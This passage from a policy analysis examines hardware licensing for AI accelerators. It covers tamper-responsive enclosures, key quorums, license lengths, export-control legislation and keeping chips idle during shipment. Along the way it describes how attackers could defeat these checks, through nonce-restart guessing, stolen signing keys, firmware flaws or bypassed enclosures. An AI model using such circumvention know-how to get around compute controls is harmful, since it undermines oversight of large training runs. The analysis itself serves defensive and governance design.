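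The variant without public-key cryptography uses AES, a standard encryption method. Each block stores a secret 256-bit key, and the issuer uses its own copy of that key to produce the license. Quantum computers threaten AES much less than they threaten common signature methods. Petrie gives the area of a suitable AES circuit as 20 square micrometers on an older manufacturing process. That must be a mistake, because only a few dozen gates would fit in that area and AES needs thousands. His conclusion that the blocks would fit is probably still right, since published AES circuits are often smaller than the signature checker.

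Unlike the blocks in the main version, these contain secrets that an attacker could extract. Petrie would give every block a different key, so that reading one wouldn't unlock the rest. The issuer would have to keep a copy of every key. For a million chips with 10,000 such blocks each, that is 10 billion keys, or 320 GB. The list would fit on an ordinary disk, and anyone who copied it could license all of those blocks.

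In the variant without cryptography, each block holds 10,000 secret bits. The nonce selects 50 of them, and a valid license must contain those 50 bits. Every license therefore reveals part of the secret, so Petrie would issue these licenses monthly and allows for about 100 over five years. Those 100 licenses would reveal at most 5,000 bits, so an attacker who had kept them all would know about half of the next 50 bits and have to guess the other 25. If the block accepts one guess per second, trying all 2^25 (about 34 million) possibilities would take about a year.

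This estimate assumes that the attacker has to answer whichever nonce comes up. If a restart produces a new nonce, as it does in the main design, the attacker could keep restarting the chip until a nonce requires mostly bits that have already been revealed. On Petrie's figures, that would cut the year to a few hours. Having many blocks wouldn't add much delay, because the attacker could work on all of them in parallel. To prevent this, each block would need to limit restarts or keep its nonce through a power cut. Restarts are also a problem for honest operators, because a chip that restarted every week would need 260 licenses in five years, which would reveal most of the secret.

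### One guarded processor instead of thousands of blocks

A different approach is to put the license check in a single processor and protect it physically. Petrie and colleagues call this flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. A small "guarantee processor" sits between the accelerator and the rest of the data center, and a sealed enclosure surrounds the accelerator and the guarantee processor.

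The guarantee processor would need a periodic license to let the accelerator work. In the 2024 version, the license would also specify the oldest software version the processor may run, so owners couldn't put off security updates forever. Without a valid license, the processor could cut the accelerator's communications or restrict its power, neither of which would do permanent damage.

Because the processor is programmable, its designers could correct mistakes by sending an update, which isn't possible with fixed circuits. The processor could also enforce rules beyond licensing, such as a limit on the size of a training run. But whoever defeats the processor controls the whole accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different manufacturers, which would vote on each decision. This would protect against a backdoor in one of them, but not against someone who breaks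 into the enclosure and bypasses all three.

Ansari considers security blocks strong because there are so many of them, but notes that they lie exposed across the chip with no protective boundary. An enclosed processor is easier to protect but is a single point of failure. He favors the enclosure for international agreements, and says both approaches still need research and development.

He also considers it an open question how much passing all data through the processor would reduce performance. Petrie and Aarne offer a partial answer, estimating that encrypting all traffic on the H100's fast links to other chips would take about 3 percent of its computing power, and encrypting all traffic to its memory about 11 percent. A processor that only enforced licenses wouldn't have to encrypt anything, so it should reduce performance less.

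If the processor is separate, someone could also divert accelerators from the supply chain before it is attached. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centers, so taking boards apart in bulk is already a business. The remedy is to pair the two chips cryptographically, so that the accelerator won't run without its own guarantee processor. That generally requires changing the accelerator, and one of the main reasons to use a separate processor is to avoid such changes.

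### What the enclosure senses and how it disables the chip

The enclosure's wall could contain a fine mesh of conducting wire. Drilling through the wall would change the mesh's electrical resistance or capacitance (its ability to hold charge), which a sensor would detect. Radio waves sent around the inside could also reveal tampering if their reflections changed, though tests of one prototype had used only metal probes. Petrie and Aarne would add sensors for radiation, lasers, voltage disturbances, and sudden temperature changes.

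Against a state that no longer allows inspections, the enclosure has to disable the accelerator before the attacker can reach the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this:

- Capacitors could send a destructive voltage through the chip. This needs no change to the main chip, so it could suit existing accelerators.
- Antifuses throughout the chip could switch permanently to a setting in which the chip doesn't work. Manufacturers would have to design these in from the start.
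- A thin layer of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, could destroy the chip's surface. This is the most experimental option.

The design needs a battery to keep the sensors working when the accelerator is unplugged. Otherwise, an attacker could unplug it before opening the enclosure. The design also has to treat a dead battery as an attack, as Petrie and colleagues specify, or the attacker could wait for the battery to run down. A battery that failed in an honest operator's warehouse would therefore permanently disable the accelerator. But the battery would also keep a protected clock running, which the chip could use to enforce expiration dates.

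A physically unclonable function (PUF) might remove the need for the battery. It derives a secret key from tiny manufacturing differences, in this case in the enclosure's wall, so damage to the wall changes the key even when the power is off. If the accelerator needed the key to decrypt its firmware, it would then no longer start. Petrie and Aarne doubt that this would stop a sophisticated attacker, who could get every chip working again after obtaining the decrypted firmware just once, perhaps from a dishonest employee. Recreating the key can also take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running chip, so the design would still need active sensors during operation.

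Companies have sold tamper-responsive enclosures for decades, mainly to protect the small processors that banks and others use for encryption. Petrie and Aarne found four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government security standard. Nobody has publicly broken these four, although someone broke an older IBM model. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether a state could defeat the best enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought a state probably could, though the cost per device was unknown.

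### Heat, repairs and false alarms

AI accelerators produce far more heat than the processors that these enclosures usually protect. Petrie and colleagues calculate that an 820-square-millimeter chip giving off 700 watts through a copper wall two centimeters thick would be about 42°C hotter than the outside of the wall, or about 62°C if the outside stayed at 20°C. That is tolerable, but the calculation leaves out thermal resistance at the joints between layers. NVIDIA's newer B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts.

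A thinner enclosure wall would conduct heat better but leave less room for sensors. Air cooling needs openings, which Petrie and Aarne would fill with a metal-coated foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path for tools. With liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

Repairs are difficult because nobody should be able to open the enclosure after the factory seals it. If each enclosure held one accelerator, an operator could replace the whole unit when it failed. Larger enclosures are quicker to design but more likely to contain a broken part. If 5 percent of accelerators failed each year, an enclosure with eight would have a 34 percent chance of at least one failure that year, and one with 72, the number in NVIDIA's NVL72 rack, would have a 97 percent chance. The maker could include spares to replace failed accelerators.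 Larger enclosures are also a greater security risk, because an attacker who opened one would get many accelerators at once.

O'Gara and colleagues worry about false alarms because even a very low rate becomes a nuisance in a large cluster. If each enclosure gave one false alarm per century, an operator with 10,000 enclosures would lose about two accelerators a week. A false alarm could destroy a chip, whereas a missing license stops it only until the next one arrives.

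| | Security blocks | Guarantee processor in an enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker has to defeat | Most of the blocks on every chip | One enclosure per accelerator or group |
| Power needed while switched off | None | A battery, unless the enclosure relies on a PUF |
| Correcting a design flaw | Only in new chips | Often by a software update |
| Changes to the main chip | Extensive | Few or none in some versions |
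| Effect on cooling and repairs | Small | Large |

Manufacturers could combine the blocks with a secure enclosure, which Petrie lists among the defenses for them. An attacker would then have to get through the enclosure in time and still deal with thousands of blocks. But the accelerator would also have the enclosure's heat, repair and battery problems.

### Prototypes and tests

Engineers have built and tested pieces of these designs. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported work on a FlexHEG demonstration made from off-the-shelf parts, at less than $5,000 per unit. They did not intend it to meet their security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use in fine detail, which could help reveal what kind of work the accelerator is doing. Neither device shows that a license check would survive a physical attack.

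The most direct physical test was of the last step, destroying the chip. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (Sencan, 2025) describes eight trials with explosives on NVIDIA's older P100. Four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had little clear effect. The successful trials show that a cheap device can destroy an accelerator beyond repair, but not that sensors would trigger it at the right moment and at no other. Few data centers would want explosives in their server racks. The talk calls the approach suitable for immediate use, but it also lists permits, trained staff and shipping rules as obstacles, and leaves for future work a container that unlicensed people can safely handle.

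The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists recommended grants of $1,229,000 for the company Amodo Design and $778,000 for a project on security layers at another company, Earendil. According to a job advertisement that jonathan h posted on the forum LessWrong, the company TamperSec develops enclosures for AI hardware, and its product prevents even nanometer-scale changes to a chip. The advertisement includes no test results.

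*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the US think tank IFP, proposes a three-year program costing about $30 million to produce a mature prototype that works in a realistic setting. On Ansari's scale, that would move the technology from "requires R&D" to "near-term", a step short of deployable. Companies would then have to adapt it to their own chips.

Some researchers would rather avoid new chip designs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes monitoring equipment that could in principle use off-the-shelf parts and fit existing AI hardware. But it works only if guards and inspectors control the site, so it can't replace a license check on chips that have been removed from the site.

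### Four to eight years to replace the old chips

Petrie and Aarne base their figure for how long older accelerators stay useful on data from Epoch AI, a research institute. Adding it to their estimate for changing the leading designs gives:

1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years at the fastest, and 4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years at the slowest

The estimate counts from when the manufacturers begin serious work. If they all began in January 2027, the old chips would drop out of frontier AI development between the autumn of 2030 and the end of 2034. CNAS's estimate is similar, at five and a half to eight years in total. This timeline is too slow for the paper's goal of large-scale deployment by 2027, which is why the paper pays close attention to enclosures and network components that could fit existing accelerators.

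The second stage depends on how fast the world keeps buying chips. An Epoch AI analysis that Petrie cites found that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips was doubling every ten months. If that continued and every new chip enforced licenses, the old chips' share of computing power would fall to about 11 percent after 2.7 years and 4 percent after 3.9 years. If purchases slowed, that share would fall more slowly.

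The share of old chips can also fall without their number falling. Ten thousand H100s without license checks could still complete 10^25 operations in a month, however many newer chips existed. A state that expected the rules to change could store some of its old chips, and later improvements in chip design wouldn't affect them.

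## Who issues licenses, and what happens when renewal fails

Even a tamper-proof chip will run for anyone who holds the license key, the private key that signs its licenses. Petrie leaves open who should hold the key, but suggests domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement. Whoever controls it can decide which data centers run, and the chips' security makes that decision hard to evade.

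The key only lets its holder sign licenses. Someone who steals a copy can therefore keep chips running but can't switch any off. To switch chips off, someone has to stop the signing, for example by ordering the issuer to refuse, cutting its connections, or destroying every copy of the key. An issuer has to guard against both theft and loss of the key, but the usual protection against loss is to make more copies, which gives thieves more chances to steal one.

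### A manufacturer, a government or a group of states

The manufacturer is the easiest issuer to set up because it already signs the firmware and keeps a list of its chips' public keys. It may also have commercial reasons to build and run a licensing system. O'Gara and colleagues point out that some customers have bought large numbers of NVIDIA's gaming chips and connected them to train AI, in breach of the company's terms of service, and that chip companies could use hardware mechanisms to enforce such terms. But the manufacturer could also refuse to renew licenses for resold chips, or for old chips to get their owners to buy new ones. Its home government could also order it to refuse renewals.

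O'Gara and colleagues think that government bodies are more likely to pursue safety without commercial influence. A regulator can publish its rules, hear appeals and answer to courts. This should work reasonably well for chips in the regulator's own country, but a foreign data center would depend on officials whom voters in its country can't remove.

A group of states could share that control. Al Ramiah and colleagues take nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as models, and separate setting rules from enforcing them and checking compliance afterwards. For licensing, states could negotiate the renewal conditions in advance, leaving the signing office only to apply them. The office would then have less room to bargain over each renewal, though states could still dispute whether a license holder had met the conditions.

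| Issuer | Main attraction | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Already has the technical systems | Refusals for commercial reasons, or on its government's orders |
| One government | Can answer to laws and courts | Foreign owners depend on a government that may become hostile |
| Group of states | No single member need control renewal | Deadlock, or a majority that acts as a bloc |

*Resourced Authority* proposes letting the people an AI agent affects decide whether it gets another license. Supporters and opponents commit amounts of a special currency, and each side's strength is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. Five supporters who commit 4 units each have a strength of (5 × 2)² = 100. One opponent who commits 36 units has a strength of 36, so the supporters win although they committed less in total. An agent needs a larger margin to start than to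 continue, and no vote can raise its computing budget above a separately certified safety limit.

The scheme also requires a minimum level of support, so an agent could lose its license because its supporters stopped voting. That might be tolerable for a city's chatbot, but the scheme would be a poor way to decide whether a government may continue a dangerous training run. The paper excludes catastrophic and irreversible harms.

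### Two signatures out of three

Petrie's main protection against a stolen key is a quorum, a rule that several independent parties must sign each license. Suppose the United States, China and an international agency hold one key each, and a license needs any two of their signatures. Any two parties can then grant or block a license, but no party can do either alone.

| Condition of the keys | Who can grant a license | Who can block one |
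|---|---|---|
| All three safe | Any two parties | Any two parties |
| The agency's key destroyed | The United States and China together | Either of them alone |
| The agency's key copied by a thief | Any two parties, or the thief with one party | Two parties, unless the thief helps the third |
| Two keys copied by the same thief | Any two parties, or the thief alone | Nobody, if the thief is willing to sign |
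| Two keys destroyed | Nobody | Nobody needs to; renewal has ended |

One stolen key is not enough to issue licenses, but it would let a party that already holds a key cheat. If the United States obtained a copy of the agency's key, for example, it could license its own chips without anyone else's approval. If one key is destroyed, the chips can keep working, but each remaining party can veto renewals. If a second key is destroyed, every chip stops permanently once its allowance runs out.

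When a license needs *k* signatures out of *n*, it takes *k* parties to grant one and *n* − *k* + 1 to block one. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so making licenses harder to grant makes them easier to block.

| Rule | Parties needed to grant | Parties needed to block | Stolen keys it withstands | Destroyed keys it withstands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two of two | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
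| Two of three | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Two of five | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Three of five | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose each key has a 2 percent chance of being stolen during the chips' working life. With two-of-three signing, the chance that a thief gets enough keys is:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12 percent

The same calculation applies to destroyed keys. Two-of-two signing would cut the risk from theft further, to 0.04 percent, but losing either key would mean losing the use of every chip, and the chance of that would be about 4 percent. These figures assume that the keys fail independently. If all three parties bought the same model of secure storage, one flaw in it could expose all three keys.

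If a license needs signatures from any two of the United States, China and the agency, the agency has the deciding vote whenever the two governments disagree. If China expected the agency to side with the United States, it would probably insist that both governments sign every license, for fear that the United States could otherwise license its own chips and cut off everyone else's. Each government could then stop the other's chips by refusing to sign, and the other could retaliate in the same way. The threat of retaliation might deter both from refusing lightly, but only if both had about as much to lose. A country with a large stock of older chips that run without licenses would have less to lose.

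There are two ways to build a quorum. The chip can hold all three public keys and count the valid signatures, in which case auditors can find the rule in the circuit. But if the keys are part of the printed circuit, a state that leaves the agreement keeps its place in the quorum for as long as the chip lasts. Alternatively, the parties can split one private key so that any two of them can jointly produce an ordinary signature. The chip then needs only one public key, and the parties can change their shares later, but they have to be sure that nobody kept a complete copy of the private key when they created it.

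A quorum also doesn't help if all the signers rely on the same false information. At two billion licenses a day, the rate in Petrie's example, nobody can examine each request, so each party would use software to sign any request that meets the agreed conditions. An operator that got a false inspection report into the shared records could obtain properly signed licenses without stealing anything.

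### Backup keys and separate batches

Petrie warns that destroying all the license keys would permanently disable the chips, since nobody can give a finished chip a new public key. He recommends several encrypted backups in different parts of the world, certified hardware for storing and using the keys, and strict control over who can enter the buildings.

Backups of the key increase the risk of theft. If each complete copy had a 1 percent chance of being stolen, five copies would have about a 5 percent chance of at least one being stolen. Encryption helps only if the thief can't also get the password. It would be safer to divide the backup into five parts kept in separate places, any three of which could restore the key, since a thief would then have to break into three places.

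A chip could also ship with a second public key, with the matching private key kept in a vault until the first private key was lost. This would work well if the first key were destroyed but poorly if it were stolen, because the chip would still accept licenses signed by the thief. An owner using those licenses would refuse any message retiring the stolen key, just as a cheating owner would refuse to revoke a stolen firmware key.

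Petrie therefore wants to use different keys for different batches of chips, to limit how many chips one theft can affect. If a million chips were divided into 100 batches of 10,000, one stolen key would unlock at most 10,000 chips, which is the number at which he considers unauthorized use a serious problem. A thousand batches of 1,000 would be safer. Neither approach helps much if the issuer keeps all the keys in one place, since a thief who can take one can presumably take the rest.

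If a batch key were stolen, the issuer's last resort would be to replace the chips in that batch. Replacing 10,000 chips at an assumed $25,000 each would cost $250 million, and the owners of most concern would not hand theirs over.

### How long a license should last

A chip cannot distinguish a refused renewal from a broken cable, so if it lets an honest data center keep running through an outage, it also lets a dishonest one keep computing for the same length of time after the issuer cuts it off.

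For 10,000 H100s at 40 percent of their peak speed, the trade-off looks like this:

| Allowance each chip keeps in reserve | Longest outage without lost work | Operations still possible after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 12 hours | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 1 day | 1 day | 3.5 × 10^23 |
| 7 days | 7 days | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 1.0 × 10^25 |

The size of each license matters less than the size of this reserve, the allowance a chip still has when it renews. Suppose an operator needs three days to renew by courier when its connection fails. If it renews thirty-day licenses with three days left, its chips hold between 3 and 33 days of allowance. With one-day licenses and the same reserve, they hold between 3 and 4 days. Both protect the operator equally well, but the one-day licenses let the issuer stop the chips much sooner. A sensible issuer would decide how long an outage operators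 should be able to survive, then make licenses as short as the burden of renewal allows.

The published designs arrive at quite different lengths, mostly for engineering reasons:

| Design | License length | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware (2024) | About a week in Petrie's example | Each license uses up permanent memory |
| Security blocks (2025) | Days | Time to restore contact by another route |
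| Blocks that count licenses | One day | About 2,000 memory bits last five years |
| Blocks without cryptography | One month | Each license reveals part of a secret |

Petrie's estimate of license traffic assumes two renewals a day. If licenses last for days, that means operators renew them long before they expire. O'Gara and colleagues don't recommend a license length and list it as an open research question.

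How long a license should last depends on its purpose. Someone who steals a chip wants to use it for years or sell it, so a thirty-day license removes nearly all of its value. If the licenses enforce an agreement to halt dangerous training, thirty days could be enough for a violator to finish the model.

Outages are also expensive. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, 10,000 idle ones cost their owner $480,000 a day, and a failure at the issuer that stopped a million would cost $48 million a day. In the 2025 design, even a large reserve does not protect against a storm that cuts both power and communications, because losing power erases the reserve.

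### The expired certificate of December 2018

On December 6, 2018, the British mobile network O2 lost its data service. About 32 million people used the network, including customers of other brands that ran on it, and most couldn't get online until that night or the next morning. SoftBank in Japan had an outage the same day. Both companies used equipment from Ericsson, which said the problem affected customers in several countries. Ericsson also said its first analysis pointed to an expired certificate in two versions of its software.

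A certificate is a signed file used to authenticate a key or a program, usually until a fixed date. O2 was cut off by accident, because someone failed to replace a certificate whose expiry date had been known since it was created. Operators thousands of miles apart went down at the same time because they ran the same software.

A license issuer could make the same kind of mistake. The servers that receive requests and return licenses would almost certainly use certificates that expire. The blocks themselves wouldn't fail this way, because the public key in Petrie's circuit has no expiry date. But if a server certificate lapsed, chips everywhere would start using up their reserves. A reserve of a few days would have covered the whole O2 outage, which is probably the best argument against licenses that last only hours.

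SoftBank recovered by going back to an older version of the software. If the fault were in a chip's licensing firmware, rollback protection could prevent this, and operators would have to wait for the manufacturer to sign a new version. A secure licensing scheme would also be designed to stop operators from setting back their clocks, as the VMware customers did.

### The dispute over kill switches

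On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain, with documents, alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful chip the company had designed to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American experts that NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. The H20 had no licensing scheme, so discussion of such controls in Washington was enough to cause trouble for sales in China.

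NVIDIA responded on August 5 with a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber. He wrote that the company's chips do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors, and that building them in would help hackers and hostile states. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. He argued that remotely wiping a lost phone is different because it is an optional feature that the user controls.

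An operating license is on the wrong side of that line, even if it is called a deadman's switch, because the issuer controls it and the owner can't decline it. But Reber's warning about hackers applies less directly to licensing than to a remote "off" command. Intruders who copied the license key could only use it to grant computing time. To stop chips, they would have to keep the issuer from signing until reserves ran out, and the issuer could use those days to recover from backups. The worst case is probably extortion, in which intruders destroy every other copy of the key and then sell licenses to owners. Petrie's security goals include preventing anyone from using the blocks to stop legitimate work.

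Reber also cited the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. Two federal agencies would each have held half of every chip's secret key, so that investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could bypass the access feature because it relied on a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. Few customers wanted the chip, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

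The comparison with Clipper is only partly fair, because Clipper's keys would have exposed private conversations, whereas a license key reveals nothing about what a chip computes. Still, Clipper already required both halves of a split key, and this reassured hardly anyone because the same government held both. Splitting a license key between two U.S. government offices would probably reassure the Chinese government just as little. Clipper also failed commercially, and buyers who can choose another AI chip will tend to avoid one that works against them.

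The objection about economic coercion is harder to answer. A government that issued licenses could threaten to shut down another country's data centers during a tariff dispute. Export controls already let the United States refuse new sales, but licensing would extend that pressure to chips that customers had already bought and built businesses around. Larger reserves would give the targeted country more time, and requiring many parties to block a renewal would make the threat harder to carry out. But that requirement would also make it easier for a few friendly states to license a cheater, because fewer approvals would be enough for renewal. Engineering can change how many people must agree to refuse a license, but it can't ensure that they refuse only for good reasons.

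O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that regulators with too much information and power over chips could hinder legitimate business or infringe on personal freedoms. They also offer the best reply to the complaint about sovereignty. If the United States feared that chips were reaching China through other countries, it might ban sales to those countries altogether. Reliable location checks, combined with the ability to deactivate diverted chips, could let the sales continue. A buyer might reasonably prefer a chip that depends on a foreign license to no chip. This argument is persuasive for countries with no good alternative supplier. It is weak for China, which is trying to build its own chips, and it doesn't apply to a country that could have bought the same chip without conditions.

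A treaty would have to be reciprocal, because a state that accepts foreign control over its own chips would want equal control over its rival's. No government has publicly agreed to such an arrangement.

### What American law requires

As of December 4, 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to passage. It is one of three export-control bills that congressional leaders had agreed to attach to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, as the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. He gave it on December 3, and *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) also reported his support. The final text was still to come. Beijing had objected to the plan months earlier (Chow, 2026,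 *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The bill would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism", a term that could easily cover operating licenses. In the version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), it mostly means checking where chips are:

| Mechanism in the June text | What it checks | Can it stop the chip? |
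|---|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories on site | Whether the chips are at the approved destination | No |
| Periodic attestations by a trusted company | Whether the company can account for all its chips | No |
| Location checks by timed messages to a trusted server | Roughly where a chip is | No |
| Other mechanisms that the Commerce Department accepts | Whether someone has illegally diverted a chip | Not as a requirement of the bill |

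The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) says the mechanisms in the version that a House committee approved in March could include audits, legal attestations or location trackers. None of these is an operating license, and the attestations are statements by companies, not reports signed by chips. The office expects the extra work to need ten full-time employees and cost $12 million through 2031. That would pay for rules, paperwork and reports, but is unlikely to pay for an office that had to sign licenses around the clock.

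The June text goes further, stating that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This clause is weaker than a ban, because it only keeps the bill from being read as an order to require kill switches and leaves open whether the department could require them under another power. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft with stronger protection, which prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process and postponed measures such as throttling until after a feasibility study.

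The department might still consider operating licenses later. Within two years of enactment, it would have to study improvements, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, and estimate the cost of defeating them at scale. It could then require improved mechanisms, but wouldn't have to. Rehman (2026) calculates in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this second stage might take about four years from enactment, and notes that the May 2025 version set shorter deadlines and made the later requirements mandatory. If the bill became law in December 2026, the requirements might not arrive until late 2030. They also wouldn't apply to chips inside the United States, so the law could not support a treaty in which both sides' chips needed licenses.

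Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former particle physicist who co-sponsored the bill, originally wanted something closer to licensing. In 2025 he told Reuters that he wanted regulators to write rules for tracking chips and preventing them from booting unless they were properly licensed under export controls. The June text includes tracking but not the boot lock.

Even the bill's tracking requirements met resistance. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had been much more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) reports that he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. NVIDIA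 did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that NVIDIA has called software location checks technically feasible and that working prototypes exist on the H100. These statements concern locating chips and are not evidence that NVIDIA could build, or would accept, a license that stops them from working.

The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 is a separate measure despite its name, and concerns AI systems, not chips.

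On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to adopt Fleet Intelligence, software that can track processors for American government audits. Such software can help an auditor find a chip only while the chip is switched on and connected.

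## Whether withholding licenses keeps chips unused in transit and storage

Tracking software such as NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence can't find a chip that is switched off in a crate, but an issuer of operating licenses can withhold a license without knowing where the chip is. However, 10,000 accelerators could still be used during a six-week trip between two inspected buildings if they left with unused allowance on their licenses, or if their owner had found a way around the license check.

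### One shipment from start to finish

The procedure below combines parts that different authors proposed separately. Nobody is publicly known to have tried it as a whole.

1. The owner announces the move. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes draft text for a treaty against very large training runs, requires at least 14 days' notice. An international technical body must approve the transfer, and inspectors may watch it.
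2. The issuer stops renewing. It makes each chip's last license short enough to run out at about the time the owner plans to shut the machines down.
3. The chips report what they have left. Each chip signs a report of its remaining allowance and the highest license number it has accepted. The report includes a nonce from the issuer, so the owner can't send an old one.
4. The owner cuts the power while inspectors watch. In both of Petrie's designs, this erases the remaining allowance.
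5. Inspectors list the chips in each crate, seal the crates, and put cameras in the warehouse.
6. At the new building, inspectors check the seals, count the chips, and examine a random sample for tampering.
7. The owner switches the chips on. They generate new nonces, and the issuer signs licenses only for chips that the inspectors have counted. With stored licenses, the issuer uses the chips' identity numbers instead.

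Some of these parts are routine, while others exist only on paper.

| Part | What exists today |
|---|---|
| Notice and approval | Draft treaty text |
| License check inside the chip | Paper designs, and a related device on a small programmable chip |
| Signed report of licenses used | Intel built one for server processors; no AI chip is known to have one for operating licenses |
| Allowance that disappears with the power | Ordinary memory behaves this way, but no AI chip is known to have the license meter |
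| Seals and cameras | Nuclear inspectors use thousands |
| Counting and inspection | Possible now, by Ansari's rating |
| New licenses on arrival | Paper designs |

*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a related device, a gate in front of a small AI accelerator. The gate holds back each job until it has verified that a separate authority approved the whole job and that nobody has used the approval before. In tests with a language model, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 that had no valid, unused approval. It delayed the start of each job by about ten microseconds.

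The gate checks approvals for single jobs, not week-long licenses, but it shows that hardware can check a signed permission and refuse to accept it twice. A reset erases the gate's key and its record of past jobs, so El-Hadedy requires that untrusted software can't reset the chip, and he leaves physical attacks out of scope. That requirement would not hold during a shipment, because an owner who is packing and unpacking the hardware could reset the chip or physically attack it.

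### Six conditions

Withholding licenses keeps the chips idle on the way only if all of the following are true.

| Condition | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| No chip has usage allowance left | The chips can run until they have used it up |
| No chip has unused stored licenses | Each saved license adds another full term |
| Nobody can reverse the expiry | The owner turns back a clock or counter and uses the same allowance again and again |
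| The license check is intact | Bypassed chips run without licenses |
| The license keys are safe | A thief can license every chip that accepts the stolen key |
| Every chip needs a license | Chips without the mechanism run as usual |

If chips leave with some allowance or a few saved licenses, the issuer can calculate the most computation they could do. In the other four failures, computation is limited only by the number of chips affected and the length of the trip. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed could complete about 1.5 × 10^25 operations in six weeks.

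An owner wouldn't need to unlock every chip to break the draft agreement, which bans training runs above 10^24 operations. About 690 chips could reach that total in six weeks. How hard it is to unlock that many depends on the method. Exploiting a firmware flaw on 690 chips takes little more effort than on one, but if the owner has to defeat thousands of security blocks on every chip, unlocking even 690 may be impractical.

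There is good reason to doubt that the check would withstand a capable owner. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a report by Intel that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the security features that protect sensitive programs and the start-up process in Intel and AMD processors. These features are among the most closely studied of their kind. The same paper warns that most AI chips lack a separate security module and that outside experts rarely get to attack the chips before release.

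The conditions also assume that an unlicensed chip stops completely. In RAND's version, it slows to 1 percent of its normal performance. Over six weeks, 10,000 chips at that speed would complete about 1.5 × 10^23 operations, the equivalent of ten hours at full speed. That would be enough to break another rule in the draft agreement, which bans further training of existing models above 10^23 operations. A slowdown that seems severe in a working data center is therefore a poor choice for chips that may spend months out of sight.

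### How much computing can leave on the truck

The issuer has more control over leftover allowance than over any other failure, because it decides how much to sign. Suppose each of the 10,000 chips leaves with one day of running time, and can do 10^15 operations a second at its peak and 40 percent of that in practice:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 operations

With seven days left, the total is about 2.4 × 10^24. The length of the trip doesn't matter, because the owner can use the allowance on any day of it.

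The limits in the draft agreement give a sense of how much computing this is:

| Running time left on each chip | Operations by 10,000 chips | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 42 minutes | 10^22 | Training above this needs approval |
| 6.9 hours | 10^23 | Further training of existing models above this is banned |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^23 | |
| 2.9 days | 10^24 | All training above this is banned |
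| 7 days | 2.4 × 10^24 | |

So one day is too little for a banned training run from scratch, but it is over three times the limit for retraining an existing model. These figures also assume a fairly low speed. The draft agreement assumes that H100s would train with less precise arithmetic at 50 percent of their peak, or about 10^15 useful operations a second per chip. At that speed, one day of leftover allowance would allow about 8.6 × 10^23 operations, and the shipment would pass 10^24 after 28 hours.

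An owner who had to set up 10,000 chips in a secret building to use one day's allowance would gain very little for the effort. A week's allowance might justify it, especially if the owner already had other chips running there and only needed to add these.

The issuer can lower the total by shortening the last license. If each chip leaves with at most one hour remaining on its license, the shipment can complete no more than 1.4 × 10^22 operations. The owner loses some flexibility, because the chips stop when the license expires even if the packers are late. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, 10,000 idle H100s cost $20,000 an hour, which seems small compared with the cost of moving them.

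Cutting the power works better, because it lowers the total from 3.5 × 10^23 to zero if the chips have no saved licenses. The inspectors have to confirm that every chip lost power, since servers often have a second power supply and some have batteries.

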